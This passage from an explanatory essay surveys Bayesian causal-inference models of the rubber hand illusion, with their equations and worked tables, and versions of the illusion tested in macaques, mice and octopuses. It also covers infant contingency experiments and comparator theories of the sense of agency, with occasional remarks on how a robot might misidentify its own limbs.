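The first term on the right is the prior. The second is the credit that one hand gets for predicting a delay near zero, and the third is the penalty for the delay actually measured. The observer answers "yes" if the total is above zero. Rearranging gives a simple rule: the hand is "mine" when $|x|<k$, where

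$$k^2=\frac{\sigma^2(\sigma_s^2+\sigma^2)}{\sigma_s^2}\left[2\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+\ln\frac{\sigma_s^2+\sigma^2}{\sigma^2}\right].$$

Chancel, Ehrsson and Ma set $\sigma_s$ to 348 ms, the actual spread of the delays in the experiment. They estimated the other values from each person's answers. On average, the prior was 0.80, and $\sigma$ rose from 116 ms with clear vision to 141 ms and then 178 ms as they added noise.

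For example, with these averages and clear vision, the prior odds of one hand are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. A measured delay of exactly zero multiplies the odds by about 3.2, which raises the probability of one hand to 93%. The probability falls as the measured delay grows, to 50% at $k$ (about 275 ms) and well under 1% at 500 ms.

To predict how often people will say "yes" at a real delay $s$, the model takes the chance that $x$ lands between $-k$ and $k$, and allows for occasional slips:

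$$P(\text{yes}\mid s)=\frac{\lambda}{2}+(1-\lambda)\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{k-s}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{-k-s}{\sigma}\right)\right].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\lambda$ is the share of trials on which the person answers at random, which averages 0.08. The table gives the formula's results for the average values and for some lower priors. It is only an illustration, because the researchers fitted the model to each participant separately.

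| Prior $p$ | Sensory error $\sigma$ | Cut-off $k$ | "Yes" at 0 ms | "Yes" at 300 ms | "Yes" at 500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 116 ms | 275 ms | 94% | 42% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 178 ms | 417 ms | 94% | 72% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 116 ms | 185 ms | 86% | 19% | 4% |
| 0.3 | 116 ms | 95 ms | 58% | 8% | 4% |
| 0.3 | 178 ms | None | 4% | 4% | 4% |

In this experiment, worse sensing and a stronger prior both widened the range of delays at which people accepted the hand as their own. Someone who measures time badly has to expect some mismatch even from a single hand, so a given mismatch is weaker evidence that the hand is not theirs, and the prior counts for more.

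The last two rows show that the effect of noise depends on the prior. If the observer starts out thinking that a single source is unlikely, enough noise makes the bracket in the formula negative, and the observer then rejects the hand even when the taps coincide exactly. Poor sensing therefore leads to false inclusion if the observer is inclined to accept things as its own, and to false exclusion if it is inclined to reject them.

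A robot that followed this rule could accept a foreign arm as its own without anybody faking a match. Degrading its camera or clock could be enough, as long as its prior favoured a single source and it kept track of its own error. This prediction comes from the formula alone, since Chancel, Ehrsson and Ma tested only people.

The irregular strokes that Litwin and colleagues used correspond to a larger $\sigma_s$ in the formula. If $\sigma_s$ doubles, an exact match multiplies the odds that there is one hand by about 6 instead of 3.2. However, the model represents only one delay per trial, not the pattern of strokes.

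### Where the prior comes from

The taps coincided on one trial in seven, so an observer who knew the design would have used a prior of about 0.14, but the fitted value was 0.80. The researchers note that this could reflect either a mistaken belief about the world or a readiness to say "yes", and the model does not distinguish between them. A high prior makes sense given experience, since a hand-shaped object where one's hand should be is nearly always one's hand.

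In another session, the researchers asked the same 15 people whether the seen and felt taps were simultaneous. They used the same robots and visual noise, but shortened the delays to make the task hard enough. A model that assumed the same sensory error in both tasks fitted both sets of answers well, and much better when each task had its own prior. The average prior was 0.83 for ownership and 0.65 for simultaneity. People with a high prior in one task tended to have a high prior in the other (correlation 0.71).

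The difference between the priors would explain how someone can notice a delay and still feel that the hand is theirs. In pilot data that Chancel, Ehrsson and Ma published in an appendix, one volunteer never judged taps 300 ms apart to be simultaneous in 24 trials, but reported owning the rubber hand on 22 of 24 trials with the same delays. The pilot also helps answer the objection that the two tasks in the main comparison used different delays, because the prior was still higher for ownership when the delays were identical. But for more than half of the ten volunteers the estimate reached its maximum of 1, so the pilot cannot show how large the difference is.

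### Do people really adjust for noise?

An observer could use a simpler rule and accept the hand as their own whenever the measured delay is below a fixed limit, however good or bad the view. Chancel, Ehrsson and Ma compared their model with this fixed-criterion model. Both have five adjustable values, so neither has the advantage of more flexibility.

Noise should affect the two differently. Suppose the limit stays at 275 ms while $\sigma$ rises from 116 to 178 ms. "Yes" answers then fall from 94% to 85% when the taps coincide, because error more often pushes the measurement past the limit, and rise from 6% to 14% when the taps are 500 ms apart. If the observer adjusts the limit, "yes" answers stay at 94% for coinciding taps and rise to 33% at 500 ms. The participants' "yes" answers rose from 93% to 95% for coinciding taps and from about 12% to about 28% at 500 ms, which looks more like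 adjustment.

The Bayesian model fits the data better, but only modestly, because a fixed limit can also fit quite well once its values are free to vary. On the Akaike information criterion, a standard score for comparing models, the Bayesian model was better by a total of 65 points (95% interval 17 to 116) across 15 people, or a little over 4 points each. On a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1, it scored 0.62, against 0.60 for the fixed limit. In a further analysis, the probability that the Bayesian model describes more people than the fixed limit was 87%, but for the simultaneity judgements it was 54%, which is close to even.

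People might also learn a separate limit for each level of noise without calculating anything. Chancel, Ehrsson and Ma think this is unlikely, because they mixed the noise levels at random and never told participants whether their answers were right.

Zoltan Dienes, who had worked with Lush on the hypnotisability experiment, raised the issue of suggestion again as a reviewer of *Uncertainty-based inference of a common cause for body ownership*, in the peer review eLife published alongside the paper. He accepted the curves but not the interpretation. He noted that people also reason in a roughly Bayesian way about medical and legal evidence, so participants could be using general reasoning to work out when they are supposed to feel the illusion, and then feeling it.

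The researchers replied that participants could hardly have worked out the expected pattern. When asked afterwards, most guessed that there had been three or four different delays, but there had been seven. A delay of 150 ms also reduced "yes" answers, even though people did not reliably notice it in the simultaneity task. Dienes answered that people can make an inference without understanding it, and that differences too small to notice individually can still produce a smooth curve. The researchers acknowledge in the published paper that participants' beliefs about the experiment may have influenced the prior. The effect of noise is harder to explain by expectation, because even specialists expected the opposite, but the experiment did not measure what participants expected.

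Dienes also asked what would happen if the noise hid nearly everything. Strangely, for a prior above one half, the formula makes $k$ grow faster than $\sigma$, so the observer says "yes" on almost every trial. This would mean that someone who could barely see the table would claim any hand lying on it as their own. The model gives this result because its noise affects only timing. It assumes that the observer can see a hand in a plausible place and posture, and a fuller model would have to make those things uncertain too.

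### Adding position

Samad, Chung and Shams (2015), in *Perception of Body Ownership Is Driven by Bayesian Sensory Inference*, had already built a model that includes space as well as time. It has four signals: where the person sees the rubber hand, where they feel their own hand, when they see a stroke and when they feel one. If $L_1$ is the probability of these signals given one source and $L_2$ their probability given two, then

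$$P(\text{one}\mid\text{signals})=\frac{L_1\,p}{L_1\,p+L_2\,(1-p)}.$$

Samad and colleagues treated errors in space and time as independent, so each $L$ is the product of a spatial part and a temporal part. A good match in time can therefore make up for a gap in space. In their simulations, with a prior of 0.5 and the hands 16 cm apart, the model nearly always inferred one source from synchronous strokes and two from strokes at least half a second apart. The simulated illusion faded as the distance between the hands approached 30 cm, much as the illusion does in people.

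The model also predicted, contrary to most of the literature, that sight and position alone should produce the illusion, without touch, if the hands are close enough and the sense of position is poor enough. Samad and colleagues covered participants' eyes while setting up the apparatus, then uncovered them and immediately asked whether the rubber hand felt like their own. Of the 63 people who saw a rubber hand, 73% agreed before any stroking. Synchronous strokes later produced more drift than no strokes.

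In a second experiment, 15 of 17 people (88%) agreed, again without touch. Their skin conductance rose more when they first saw the hand, and when it was threatened with scissors, than in people who saw a rubber arm hanging from a shelf or no arm. This supports the prediction, though the participants may also have expected to own a hand that lay where theirs should be. An earlier research group had found drift without touch, but its participants said informally that they had not felt ownership. Samad and colleagues suspect that previous trials with stroking had affected those participants.

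According to the model, asynchronous stroking should strongly indicate two sources, but people's sense of where their hand was still drifted significantly towards the rubber hand. Samad and colleagues suggest that a constant lag is a kind of match, because each stroke on one hand reliably follows a stroke on the other. Dienes later made a similar point about the robot taps. A model based only on the size of the delay omits this evidence. However, if a machine relied only on consistent correlation, it would accept a delayed copy of its own signals.

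The model also predicts too much drift. Samad and colleagues assumed an error of 1 mm for vision and 15 mm for the felt position of the hand. When the brain infers that both signals come from one source, it should average the two positions, weighting each by the inverse of its variance, so vision counts 225 times as much. A person should then feel their hand less than 1 mm from the rubber one. In experiments, the felt position typically drifts only 15 to 30% of the way. A rival account, which roboticists have tested on a robot, proposes that drift occurs because the brain merges prediction errors, without deciding whether the signals come from one source or two.

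### Looking for the calculation in the brain

In *Causal Inference of Body Ownership in the Posterior Parietal Cortex*, Chancel, Iriye and Ehrsson (2022) repeated the delay task in a brain scanner. Thirty people watched a three-dimensional video of a rubber hand while a robot tapped their real one, and each made 140 judgements. They said "yes" on 84% of trials when the taps coincided. The researchers fitted the model to each person's answers, then looked for brain areas whose activity rose and fell with the model's predicted probability of "yes".

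They found such areas in the left posterior parietal cortex, which combines sight, touch and the position of the limbs. They had expected the same in the premotor cortex, but its activity did not follow the model's predictions, although it was higher on "yes" trials than on "no" trials. Fang and colleagues had found that some premotor neurons in monkeys did fit a causal-inference model, in a task where sight and felt position conflicted. The premotor cortex may therefore deal more with space than with timing.

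The scans do not help to decide between the Bayesian model and the fixed rule, because the researchers did not vary visual noise. With only one level of noise, $k$ is a constant and the two models make identical predictions. The parietal cortex may carry out the inference, or it may respond to how well sight and touch match while other areas make the decision.

### How much the model explains

Samad and colleagues' model has to specify, before any evidence arrives, how far away a hand might be and how long a person might wait for a stroke. Samad and colleagues described these ranges only as large. In *More Plausible Models of Body Ownership Could Benefit Virtual Reality Applications* (2021), Moritz Schubert and Dominik Endres rebuilt the model and found that it works only if the ranges are absurdly wide. The standard deviations they report are $10^{35}$ millimetres and $10^{35}$ milliseconds,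 far beyond the size and age of the universe.

The width of the ranges matters because a gap of 16 cm is more than ten times the assumed error in felt position. If there is only one hand, such a gap is over $10^{24}$ times less likely than matching positions. One hand can still be the more probable explanation in the model, but only if two separate hands would be even less likely to end up so close, as is the case when each could have been anywhere in the universe. When Schubert and Endres reduced the ranges to 10 metres and 10 seconds, the predicted probability of the illusion fell below one in ten million.

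They tried to fix the model by limiting the ranges to an arm's reach, the walls of a room and a wait of one hour. The probability of one source then stayed below 0.1% for gaps of 14 cm or more, although people often report the illusion at 15 cm. Raising the prior to 0.99 did not help enough either. They concluded that the model needs more kinds of sensory evidence. The model also treats the illusion as a single decision, although the feeling takes several seconds to develop. Schubert and Endres (2022) have since worked on that limitation in *Extending the Bayesian Causal Inference of Body Ownership Modell Across Time*.

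This criticism does not apply to the 2022 model, which deals only with timing and uses a spread of 348 ms. When Chancel, Ehrsson and Ma let that spread vary from person to person, the fit did not improve enough to justify the extra parameter. Because their model leaves out position, its success does not support the spatial part of the theory. In *The Perception of the Whole*, Chancel, O'kane and Ehrsson applied causal inference to illusions of owning a full body. Bertoni, Mastria and colleagues (2023) were more cautious in *The self and the Bayesian brain*, describing evidence that fully supports the Bayesian view as scarce.

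A philosophical objection would remain even if the theory fitted all the data. *Multisensory Soup with Bayesian Croutons*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that inferring a common cause does not amount to ownership. A person who sees a dog and hears a bark may infer one source without feeling that the dog is part of them. The theory needs a further step to get from "one source" to "my hand". The usual one is that proprioception gives information only about one's own body, so whatever shares a source with it must be one's own. The paper calls this circular, because the brain would already have to treat what it senses through proprioception as its own, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

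The experiment on simultaneity partly supports this objection. Chancel, Ehrsson and Ma used the same equations for both tasks and changed only the meaning of "one source", from "the rubber hand is my hand" to "the taps happened together", so nothing in the mathematics is specific to ownership. The model can still explain why a person accepts one object as their own and rejects another, given that they already treat some signals as coming from their body. But it does not explain how they come to treat those signals that way, or why accepting the object should feel like anything.

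The same conference paper warns that a theorist can add a new prior whenever a prediction fails. That is a fair worry about attempts to account for posture, shape and the feel of wood by adding more expectations. It applies less to the timing model, which fits a person's answers in 21 conditions with five parameters and correctly predicted that poor vision would strengthen the illusion.

A robot's designer can supply the starting point the theory assumes by wiring in joint sensors and labelling their readings as the robot's own. The robot could then use causal inference to extend the boundary from those sensors to the arm in its camera's view. If someone fed false readings into the sensors, the same inference would extend the boundary to the wrong arm, even if the robot calculated correctly.

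## Monkeys, mice and octopuses

An animal cannot report whether a rubber limb feels like its own, so experimenters look for behaviour they would expect if it did. They can threaten the fake limb and watch whether the animal defends itself, or show the animal its arm in the wrong place and measure how far its reaches miss. In monkeys they can also record from single nerve cells, which is rarely possible in people. None of these methods measures the feeling of ownership itself. In Live Science's *'Rubber paw illusion'*, the neuroscientist Tamar Makin calls that feeling arguably the most critical part of embodiment and the least accessible in species without language.

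A mouse that jumps when someone pinches a rubber tail may only be startled, or it may be paying more attention to the tail after watching a brush move over it. It may also have learned to expect the pinch, because it felt a touch each time it saw the brush touch the rubber tail. Asynchronous stroking controls for fright, as it does in people, but it controls poorly for learning, because animals also learn best from events that coincide. A better control for learning keeps the strokes synchronous and changes the shape or posture of the fake limb. An association should form just as well with a block of plastic, whereas in people ownership often depends on seeing a plausible body part.

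### Macaques reaching with a displaced arm

Michael Graziano and colleagues found cells in the parietal cortex of monkeys that responded both to where a monkey saw a fake arm and to where it felt its own. According to *The building blocks of the full body ownership illusion*, an object affected these cells only if it had the anatomical features of the limb. The fake arm was very realistic because a taxidermist had prepared it from a monkey of the same species.

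Wen Fang, Liping Wang and colleagues looked for the same kind of mistake in behaviour. *Representation of Bodily Self-Consciousness in the Macaque Brain* (2019), from the Institute of Neuroscience of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describes their experiment. Macaques and people reached for a target with an arm they could not see, while a video system showed them an arm displaced from the real one. A monkey that took the seen arm for its own would guide that arm to the target, so its real hand would miss to one side. The size of this error indicates how much the monkey relied on the seen arm.

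Fang and colleagues fitted a causal-inference model to these errors, similar to the one in the previous section but using position instead of timing. From each reach, they could estimate the probability that the monkey had attributed the seen arm and the felt arm to a single source. The combined activity of neurons in the premotor cortex tracked this probability, and indicated a lower probability when a wooden object replaced the arm. Among the human volunteers, those whose reaches implied a higher probability of a single source also reported a stronger feeling that the arm was theirs.

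The same laboratory later studied single neurons in more detail, recording 412 premotor and 238 parietal neurons in three macaques (Qi, Fang and colleagues, 2022, *Neural dynamics of causal inference in the macaque frontoparietal circuit*). The monkeys' errors grew as the seen arm moved further from the real one, then levelled off or shrank beyond about 20 degrees. If their brains had always blended the two positions, the errors would have kept growing.

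Qi and colleagues recorded how each neuron fired when the seen and felt arms were in the same place, and when the monkey could only feel its arm. They then measured which of these patterns the neuron's firing resembled when the arms were in different places. In 11.7% of premotor neurons and 7.6% of parietal neurons, the resemblance varied with the model's probability that what the monkey saw and felt came from one source. Premotor activity carried this information even before the target appeared, when the monkey could not yet plan its reach, while parietal activity carried it only afterwards.

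The monkeys' prior also changed with experience. A monkey was more likely to infer one source if it had probably done so on the previous trial. Before the next displacement began, 29 premotor neurons (7%) still reflected the previous trial. A machine that updated its prior in this way should accept a foreign limb more readily after a run of good matches.

Nothing threatened the monkeys, so fear cannot explain their errors, and the direction of their gaze did not predict the neural signal. Learning is harder to rule out, because the monkeys had trained on the task for rewards. In Qi and colleagues' version, the virtual arm also moved whenever the real one did, so the monkeys could have used it like a pointer on a screen. The results with the wooden object are evidence against this, because wood should make an equally good pointer. Even so, the reaches show only where the monkeys took their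 arm to be. The evidence linking the reaches to ownership comes from people who did the task and could describe what they felt.

### Rubber tails and a painted paw

Makoto Wada and colleagues devised a version of the illusion for mice in 2016. A mouse stands in a steel tube with its own tail hidden and a rubber tail in view. An experimenter strokes both tails for about a minute, then firmly grasps the rubber one. Someone scores the mouse's head movement from the video, on a scale from 0 for no response to 1 for an immediate turn or retreat. *Multisensory modulation of body ownership in mice* (Buckmaster, Rathmann-Bloch and colleagues, 2020) recounts that Wada's mice responded less after asynchronous stroking or when a barrier hid the rubber tail.

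The same group has repeated the test twice while studying genes linked to autism. Wada, Ide and colleagues (2019), in *Rubber tail illusion is weakened in Ca2+-dependent activator protein for secretion 2*, compared 12 normal mice with 13 that lacked the gene *Caps2*. Wada, Shinoda and Uchino (2026), in *Rubber tail illusion is not obvious in SH3 and multiple ankyrin repeat*, compared 13 normal mice with 12 that lacked the gene *Shank3*. The table gives the average scores of the normal mice.

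| What happened to the mouse | 2019 score | 2026 score |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous stroking, then a grasp of the rubber tail | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Asynchronous stroking, then a grasp of the rubber tail | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| A grasp of the rubber tail with no stroking | 0.38 | Not tested |
| A grasp of the real tail with no stroking | 0.48 | 0.63 |

Much of the response does not depend on stroking. In 2019 the mice reacted almost as strongly when neither tail had been stroked as after synchronous stroking, so fright or curiosity could account for most of the score. The difference between synchronous and asynchronous stroking is small, and the 2019 figures probably exaggerate it. An analysis of all 15 days and both kinds of mice found no reliable effect of timing. The researchers then selected, for each mouse, the run of 21 trials in which the two conditions differed most. When they shuffled the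 data and repeated this selection, they got a larger difference only 7 times in 1,000. This suggests that the effect is real but doesn't show how large it is. The 2026 figures are averages over all eight days, and the difference of 0.07 was statistically significant.

The mice without *Caps2* reacted to a grasp of their real tail as strongly as normal mice did (0.47), but synchronous stroking did not increase their response to the rubber tail. This suggests that the effect of timing depends on more than how readily a mouse reacts. The mice without *Shank3* showed no clear effect of timing either, but they reacted weakly to everything, including a grasp of the real tail.

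The experimenter's expectations could also affect the result. Someone who strokes both tails by hand will almost certainly know whether the strokes match, and might then grasp the rubber tail a little harder. In 2026, a member of staff scored the videos without knowing the condition, but this does not remove the risk.

Buckmaster and colleagues found a more consistent effect with a different control. Their fake tail was a photograph of a real one glued to heavy paper. On some days they stroked it and the mouse's own tail together, and on others they only mimed the strokes, a centimetre above both. Of the 15 mice with usable data, 14 responded more after the real strokes. But miming removes touch, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of timing. A minute of brushing might have made the mice more alert.

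For *Embodiment of an artificial limb in mice*, Zineb Hayatou, Luc Estebanez and colleagues used motors instead of an experimenter's hands. They held the heads of ten mice still and showed each mouse a painted, 3D-printed copy of its right forelimb, with the real one hidden below. Brushes stroked both for two minutes at irregular intervals. Then a motor swung a white arrow-shaped object to within a centimetre of the fake paw. The researchers chose a fast-moving object as the threat because a laboratory mouse has no reason to fear the sight of a knife.

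The mice glanced towards the object whether the stroking had been synchronous or asynchronous. About a second later, they looked towards it again if the stroking had been synchronous, while after asynchronous stroking their eyes returned to rest. When the object appeared with no stroking and no fake limb, their eyes barely moved, so a reflex to the object explains little of the result.

Attention and learning could explain more of it, since animals often look longer at things they are attending to. For two minutes, every brush that reached the fake paw had come with a touch, so the mouse had good reason to watch whatever approached that spot next. Wada and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Shokur and colleagues, in which monkeys saw touches on an avatar's hand in time with touches on their own. Neurons in the touch area of the monkeys' brains came to respond to touches on the avatar.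 Either ownership or a learned association would produce this response.

Hayatou and colleagues partly separated the two explanations by replacing the fake paw with a white block. The effect of timing shrank but did not disappear, as expected if association produced some of it and the shape of a limb added the rest. However, the same nine mice saw the block 40 days after the paw, so they may have become used to the threat. The researchers think this could have weakened the response overall but is unlikely to explain the smaller effect of timing.

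The researchers had expected the mice's pupils to widen more after synchronous stroking, as a sign of stronger emotion, but they widened more after asynchronous stroking. One explanation they offer is that the mice looked longer at the bright white object after synchronous stroking, and the extra light narrowed their pupils. The researchers also could not tell whether the mice tried to pull the real paw away, because a cuff held it in place.

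### Octopuses and a gel arm

In *Rubber arm illusion in octopus*, Kawashima and Ikeda (2025) tested whether octopuses would accept a fake arm as their own. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Octopuses Fall for the Rubber Hand Illusion, Just Like Humans*, an opaque partition hid one of the animal's arms, and a soft gel model of an arm hung from the partition in view. The experimenters stroked both arms with plastic calipers for about eight seconds, then pinched only the fake one with steel tweezers. If the octopus then pulled an arm back, changed colour or moved away, Kawashima and Ikeda took this as a sign that it had accepted the fake arm.

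All six octopuses defended themselves. In *Body ownership*, a commentary on the experiment, Cadete and Longo (2025) report that after synchronous stroking the animals pulled back the real arm on 79% of trials, changed posture on 56%, changed colour on 47% and fled on 25%. They pulled back the arm on no more than 10% of trials in each of the three control conditions: asynchronous stroking, no stroking, and synchronous stroking with the real arm curved and the fake one straight. The other responses almost vanished in these conditions too.

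The trials without stroking rule out fright at the tweezers as the explanation. The trials with mismatched posture are a stronger control than any in the mouse experiments, because the strokes on the real and fake arms still coincided. An octopus that had only learned to expect a touch when it saw one, or had only become more interested in the fake arm, should have reacted whether its own arm was curved or straight. Cadete and Longo add that a reflex to a single cue would not depend on sight, touch and position together, or produce such varied responses. The octopuses also pulled back their own hidden arm, which would not protect the fake one, so they behaved as if they had been pinched themselves.

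The main weakness is the small number of animals. Repeated trials with the same six octopuses are not independent evidence. Scientific American's *Freaky ‘Rubber Hand’ Illusion Works on Octopuses, Too* describes them as the six that met the researchers' test conditions, so other octopuses might respond less. The controls also did not include an object of a different shape, so it is unknown whether an octopus would accept a stick, for example. Kawashima told the magazine that the researchers had made the arm realistic because people do not accept a hand of the wrong shape.

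The result is still surprising because of how an octopus controls its body. Each arm can bend in almost any direction and organise its own movements without the central brain, which lacks the orderly map of the body found in mammals. Yet to reject a straight arm when its own is curved, an octopus has to compare the shape it sees with the shape it feels. An animal can apparently do this without a body map like ours.

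Cadete and Longo consider the possibility that octopuses have sophisticated defences but no experience of owning an arm, since defensive responses probably evolved long before consciousness. They are inclined to think that octopuses do have this experience, partly because octopuses also groom and hide an arm after an injection of acid, as an animal in pain might. The philosopher Kristin Andrews told Scientific American that the experiment seems to offer evidence of bodily self-awareness, but warned against assuming that octopuses separate a core self from the body as people do.

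### A mistake that evolved twice

The last common ancestor of humans and mice was a small insect-eating mammal that lived about 75 million years ago, and both species may have inherited their susceptibility to the illusion from it. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses probably resembled a worm and lived about 600 million years ago. Cadete and Longo therefore think it almost certain that octopuses and mammals evolved this susceptibility separately. They draw on the ethologist Konrad Lorenz's argument that species may share a trait merely because they inherited it from a common ancestor, but when distant lineages evolve the same trait independently, similar pressures probably produced it.

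The pressure in this case may come from having to guard a body that the animal both sees and feels. A match between what it sees and what it feels is easy to detect and usually a reliable sign that a limb is its own, but any animal that relies on this sign will make mistakes when an experimenter fakes the match. If this explanation is right, a machine that used the same method should make the same mistake, even though it shares no ancestry with any animal.

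Two lineages are not much evidence for such a general claim. Octopuses were the first animals outside the mammals to show the illusion, and Kawashima and Ikeda tested only one species. Tests on birds, fish and insects would help, especially if some did not show the illusion, because researchers could then look for what those species do differently. The two lineages may also not be fully independent, because if their worm-like ancestor already had nerve cells that learned from coinciding signals, the methods of both mammals and octopuses could have evolved from those cells. All the animals tested so far have bodies that can be injured, so the experiments cannot show whether a program with no body to protect would make the same mistake.

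The animals may not be making the same mistake. The macaques misjudged where their arm was, the mice looked longer at a threat, and the octopuses defended themselves. In people, these effects can occur separately. Delayed video, for example, can shift the felt position of a hand without producing ownership. Experimenters could test whether the effects also occur separately in other animals by measuring both reaching errors and defensive responses in the same monkeys.

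## Recognising one's own movements, and disowning one's own limbs

In the classic rubber hand illusion, the participant sits still while an experimenter supplies matching sight and touch. Someone who moves has better evidence of what belongs to their body, because they know roughly what they are about to do and can check whether what they see moves the same way. Another person's hand might match theirs briefly, but it is unlikely to follow a series of movements they make up on the spot.

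Contingency measures how good this evidence is. Suppose a baby lies under a mobile for 60 seconds and kicks during 20 of them. The mobile swings in 18 of the 20 seconds with a kick and in 4 of the 40 seconds without one. If $a$ is a kick and $m$ is a swing, the contingency is

$$P(m\mid a)-P(m\mid \text{no }a)=\frac{18}{20}-\frac{4}{40}=0.9-0.1=0.8.$$

Now suppose a draught keeps the mobile moving, so that it swings in 18 of the 20 seconds with a kick and in 36 of the 40 without. Kicks and swings coincide as often as before, but the contingency is $0.9-0.9=0$ because the kicks make no difference. A strongly negative value would be as informative as a positive one, because if the mobile stopped whenever the baby kicked, the baby would still be controlling it.

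### Babies watching their own legs

One's own body follows one's movements almost perfectly, while toys and other people follow them only loosely. Bahrick and Watson (1985), in *Detection of Intermodal Proprioceptive-Visual Contingency as a Potential Basis of Self-Perception*, proposed that babies could use this difference to tell themselves from everything else. They sat each baby in front of two televisions for four minutes. One showed the baby's own legs live, and the other showed a recording, which in most of the experiments was of the previous baby's legs. This balanced the amount of movement on the two screens across the group. All the babies wore yellow booties.

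| Age | What the recording showed | Could the babies see their own legs directly? | Share of looking time spent on the recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | Another baby's legs | Yes | 65% |
| 5 months | Another baby's legs | No | 66% |
| 5 months | The baby's own legs, filmed earlier | No | 69% |
| 3 months | Another baby's legs | No | 47% |

The five-month-olds could tell the two pictures apart, and preferred the one they did not control. When a large bib hid their legs, they could not compare the picture with the sight of their own legs, so they must have compared it with the movements they felt. Recognising their own legs or clothes cannot explain the preference, because 18 of 20 babies still preferred the recording when both screens showed their own legs. Those 20 had already watched a live picture of their legs while the researchers filmed them, and may have become bored with it,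 but they would still have had to tell the live picture from the recording.

The three-month-olds had no preference as a group, but most had strong individual preferences. Fourteen spent most of the time looking at their own legs, twelve at the other baby's, and only three divided their time fairly evenly. Bahrick and Watson suggest that at about this age babies lose interest in what they control perfectly and become more interested in other people. They acknowledge that babies who always favoured one side would produce the same pattern. They also say that their results do not show whether a baby took the legs on the screen to be its own or only noticed that they matched its movements. The same doubt applies to the video-game test in the next section, where players must find the character they control.

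### Kicking to move a mobile

In experiments that began in 1969, researchers tied a ribbon from a baby's ankle to an overhead mobile, so that kicking moved the mobile. Babies of two or three months soon kicked more, mainly with the tied leg. This learning doesn't seem to need much practice at moving. *Effects of Gahvora Cradling on Learning, Motor Behavior, and Expression of Affect* reports the same learning in three-month-olds in Tajikistan who had spent most of their lives with their limbs bound in a traditional cradle.

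Babies can also learn from delayed effects of their movements. *Did I just do that?* describes an experiment in which babies of six to eight months had to make a large arm movement to get a response. A delay of one or two seconds weakened their learning, and three seconds prevented it. The rubber hand illusion, by contrast, fades at delays of around 200 to 300 milliseconds. The ages and tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but an event can apparently come soon enough after an action to seem like its result, yet far too late to seem like part of the body.

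Many psychologists took the extra kicking as a sign that babies know they are moving the mobile. Lorijn Zaadnoordijk and colleagues answered with a simulated baby, or "babybot", that kicks more without representing causes. Xu and Triesch (2026) built a simple version in *Infants and Mobiles*. Each of its four limbs starts with a 20% chance of moving at each step. When a limb moves, the program raises that limb's chance of moving by 1% if the mobile then swings, and lowers it by 0.5% if the mobile does not. Before long the limb tied to the mobile moves more than the others, although nothing in the program represents that limb as the cause of the swing.

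When researchers disconnect the mobile, real babies often kick even more for a while before they give up, whereas the babybot's kicking can only decline. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues therefore studied this burst of kicking in babies aged three to four and a half months while recording the electrical activity of their brains. *From movement to action* reports that babies whose brains showed a surprise response to the missing effect also had a stronger burst, specifically in the limb that had been producing the effect. This is good evidence that those babies had predicted the effect, but weaker evidence that they thought of themselves as causing it.

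Other programs do produce the burst. Xu and Triesch's own model compares how the mobile moves when a given limb moves with how it moves overall. The bigger the difference, the more the model uses that limb. It also gets a bonus for surprising results, which makes it kick harder when the mobile is disconnected. But Xu and Triesch chose the size of the bonus to fit data from babies, so the close match is not independent support for the model. The neural network in *A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm* (2025), which explores and predicts the results of its actions, can also produce the burst. Xu and Triesch point out that it does so without explicitly modelling agency or surprise. So even the burst alone doesn't show that a baby has a sense of agency.

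Xu and Triesch propose a better test, which they have run only in simulation. The mobile moves by itself and stops when the baby moves one particular limb. A learner that repeats whatever makes the mobile swing should move that limb less, because doing so stops the reward, while a learner that looks for what it can influence should move it more. The same design could show whether an artificial agent has identified what it controls or has only learned which actions are rewarded.

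### Predicting the result of a command

In the comparator model, the brain recognises its own actions within a fraction of a second by comparing what it senses with what it predicted. *Temporal adaptation of sensory attenuation for self-touch* applies the model to a person touching their left arm with their right hand. A forward model, which has learned how the body responds to commands, uses a copy of the command to the right arm (the efference copy) to predict what the left arm will feel. The brain weakens the sensation if the touch matches the prediction. A touch that doesn't match feels stronger and probably has another cause.

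This would explain why people find it hard to tickle themselves. In an experiment by Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and colleagues, described by Georgie and colleagues, participants moved a robot arm with their left hand, and a second robot copied the movement to stroke their right hand. The more the researchers delayed the strokes or altered their path, the more the strokes tickled. Participants caused every touch, but a touch felt more like someone else's when it was less like what they would have predicted.

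The prediction can change quickly. In *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch*, participants moved a robot's stylus with their right hand while another robot stroked their left forearm. One stroke came immediately and another 150 milliseconds late, and participants said which tickled more. After a period in which every movement produced a delayed touch, they chose the delayed stroke less often. Their brains seemed to have learned to expect the delay.

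A robot with a slow camera would need to adapt in the same way to recognise its own arm. But it might then learn to accept another arm that copied its movements with a constant delay.

Physiologists proposed the comparator in 1950 to explain how animals control their movements, and a lot of evidence supports it in that role. Researchers began using it to explain the sense of agency only around 2000. Zaadnoordijk, Besold and Hunnius, in *A match does not make a sense*, argue that this explanation is incomplete because a comparison shows only that a prediction equals an observation. A sense of agency requires something more like "my action caused this event", and the comparison supplies neither the cause nor the owner.

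Zaadnoordijk and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot built by Guido Schillaci and colleagues. The robot predicts the noise of its own motors and filters it out, so it handles predictable and unpredictable sounds differently. An observer might label the two groups "self" and "other", but the robot has no such labels unless an engineer adds them or the robot works out why the predictions match. Zaadnoordijk's team compares the robot to a factory machine that sorts nuts from bolts without a concept of either.

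How much this matters depends on what the robot is for, since it can ignore its own noise without any idea of itself. Researchers have found a comparator, or something like one, in language models, but such a finding doesn't by itself show that a machine represents itself as the cause of anything.

Researchers also dispute whether the brain makes a separate prediction at all. Liesner and Kunde (2021), in *Environment-Related and Body-Related Components of the Minimal Self*, prefer the ideomotor theory, in which people choose a movement by imagining its result. To grasp a cup, someone imagines how the grasp will feel, and this brings about the movement that has usually produced that feeling. The imagined feeling is both the goal and the prediction. In both theories, the brain compares an expected sensation with the actual one, so the tickling experiments do not clearly favour either.

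### Someone else's hand

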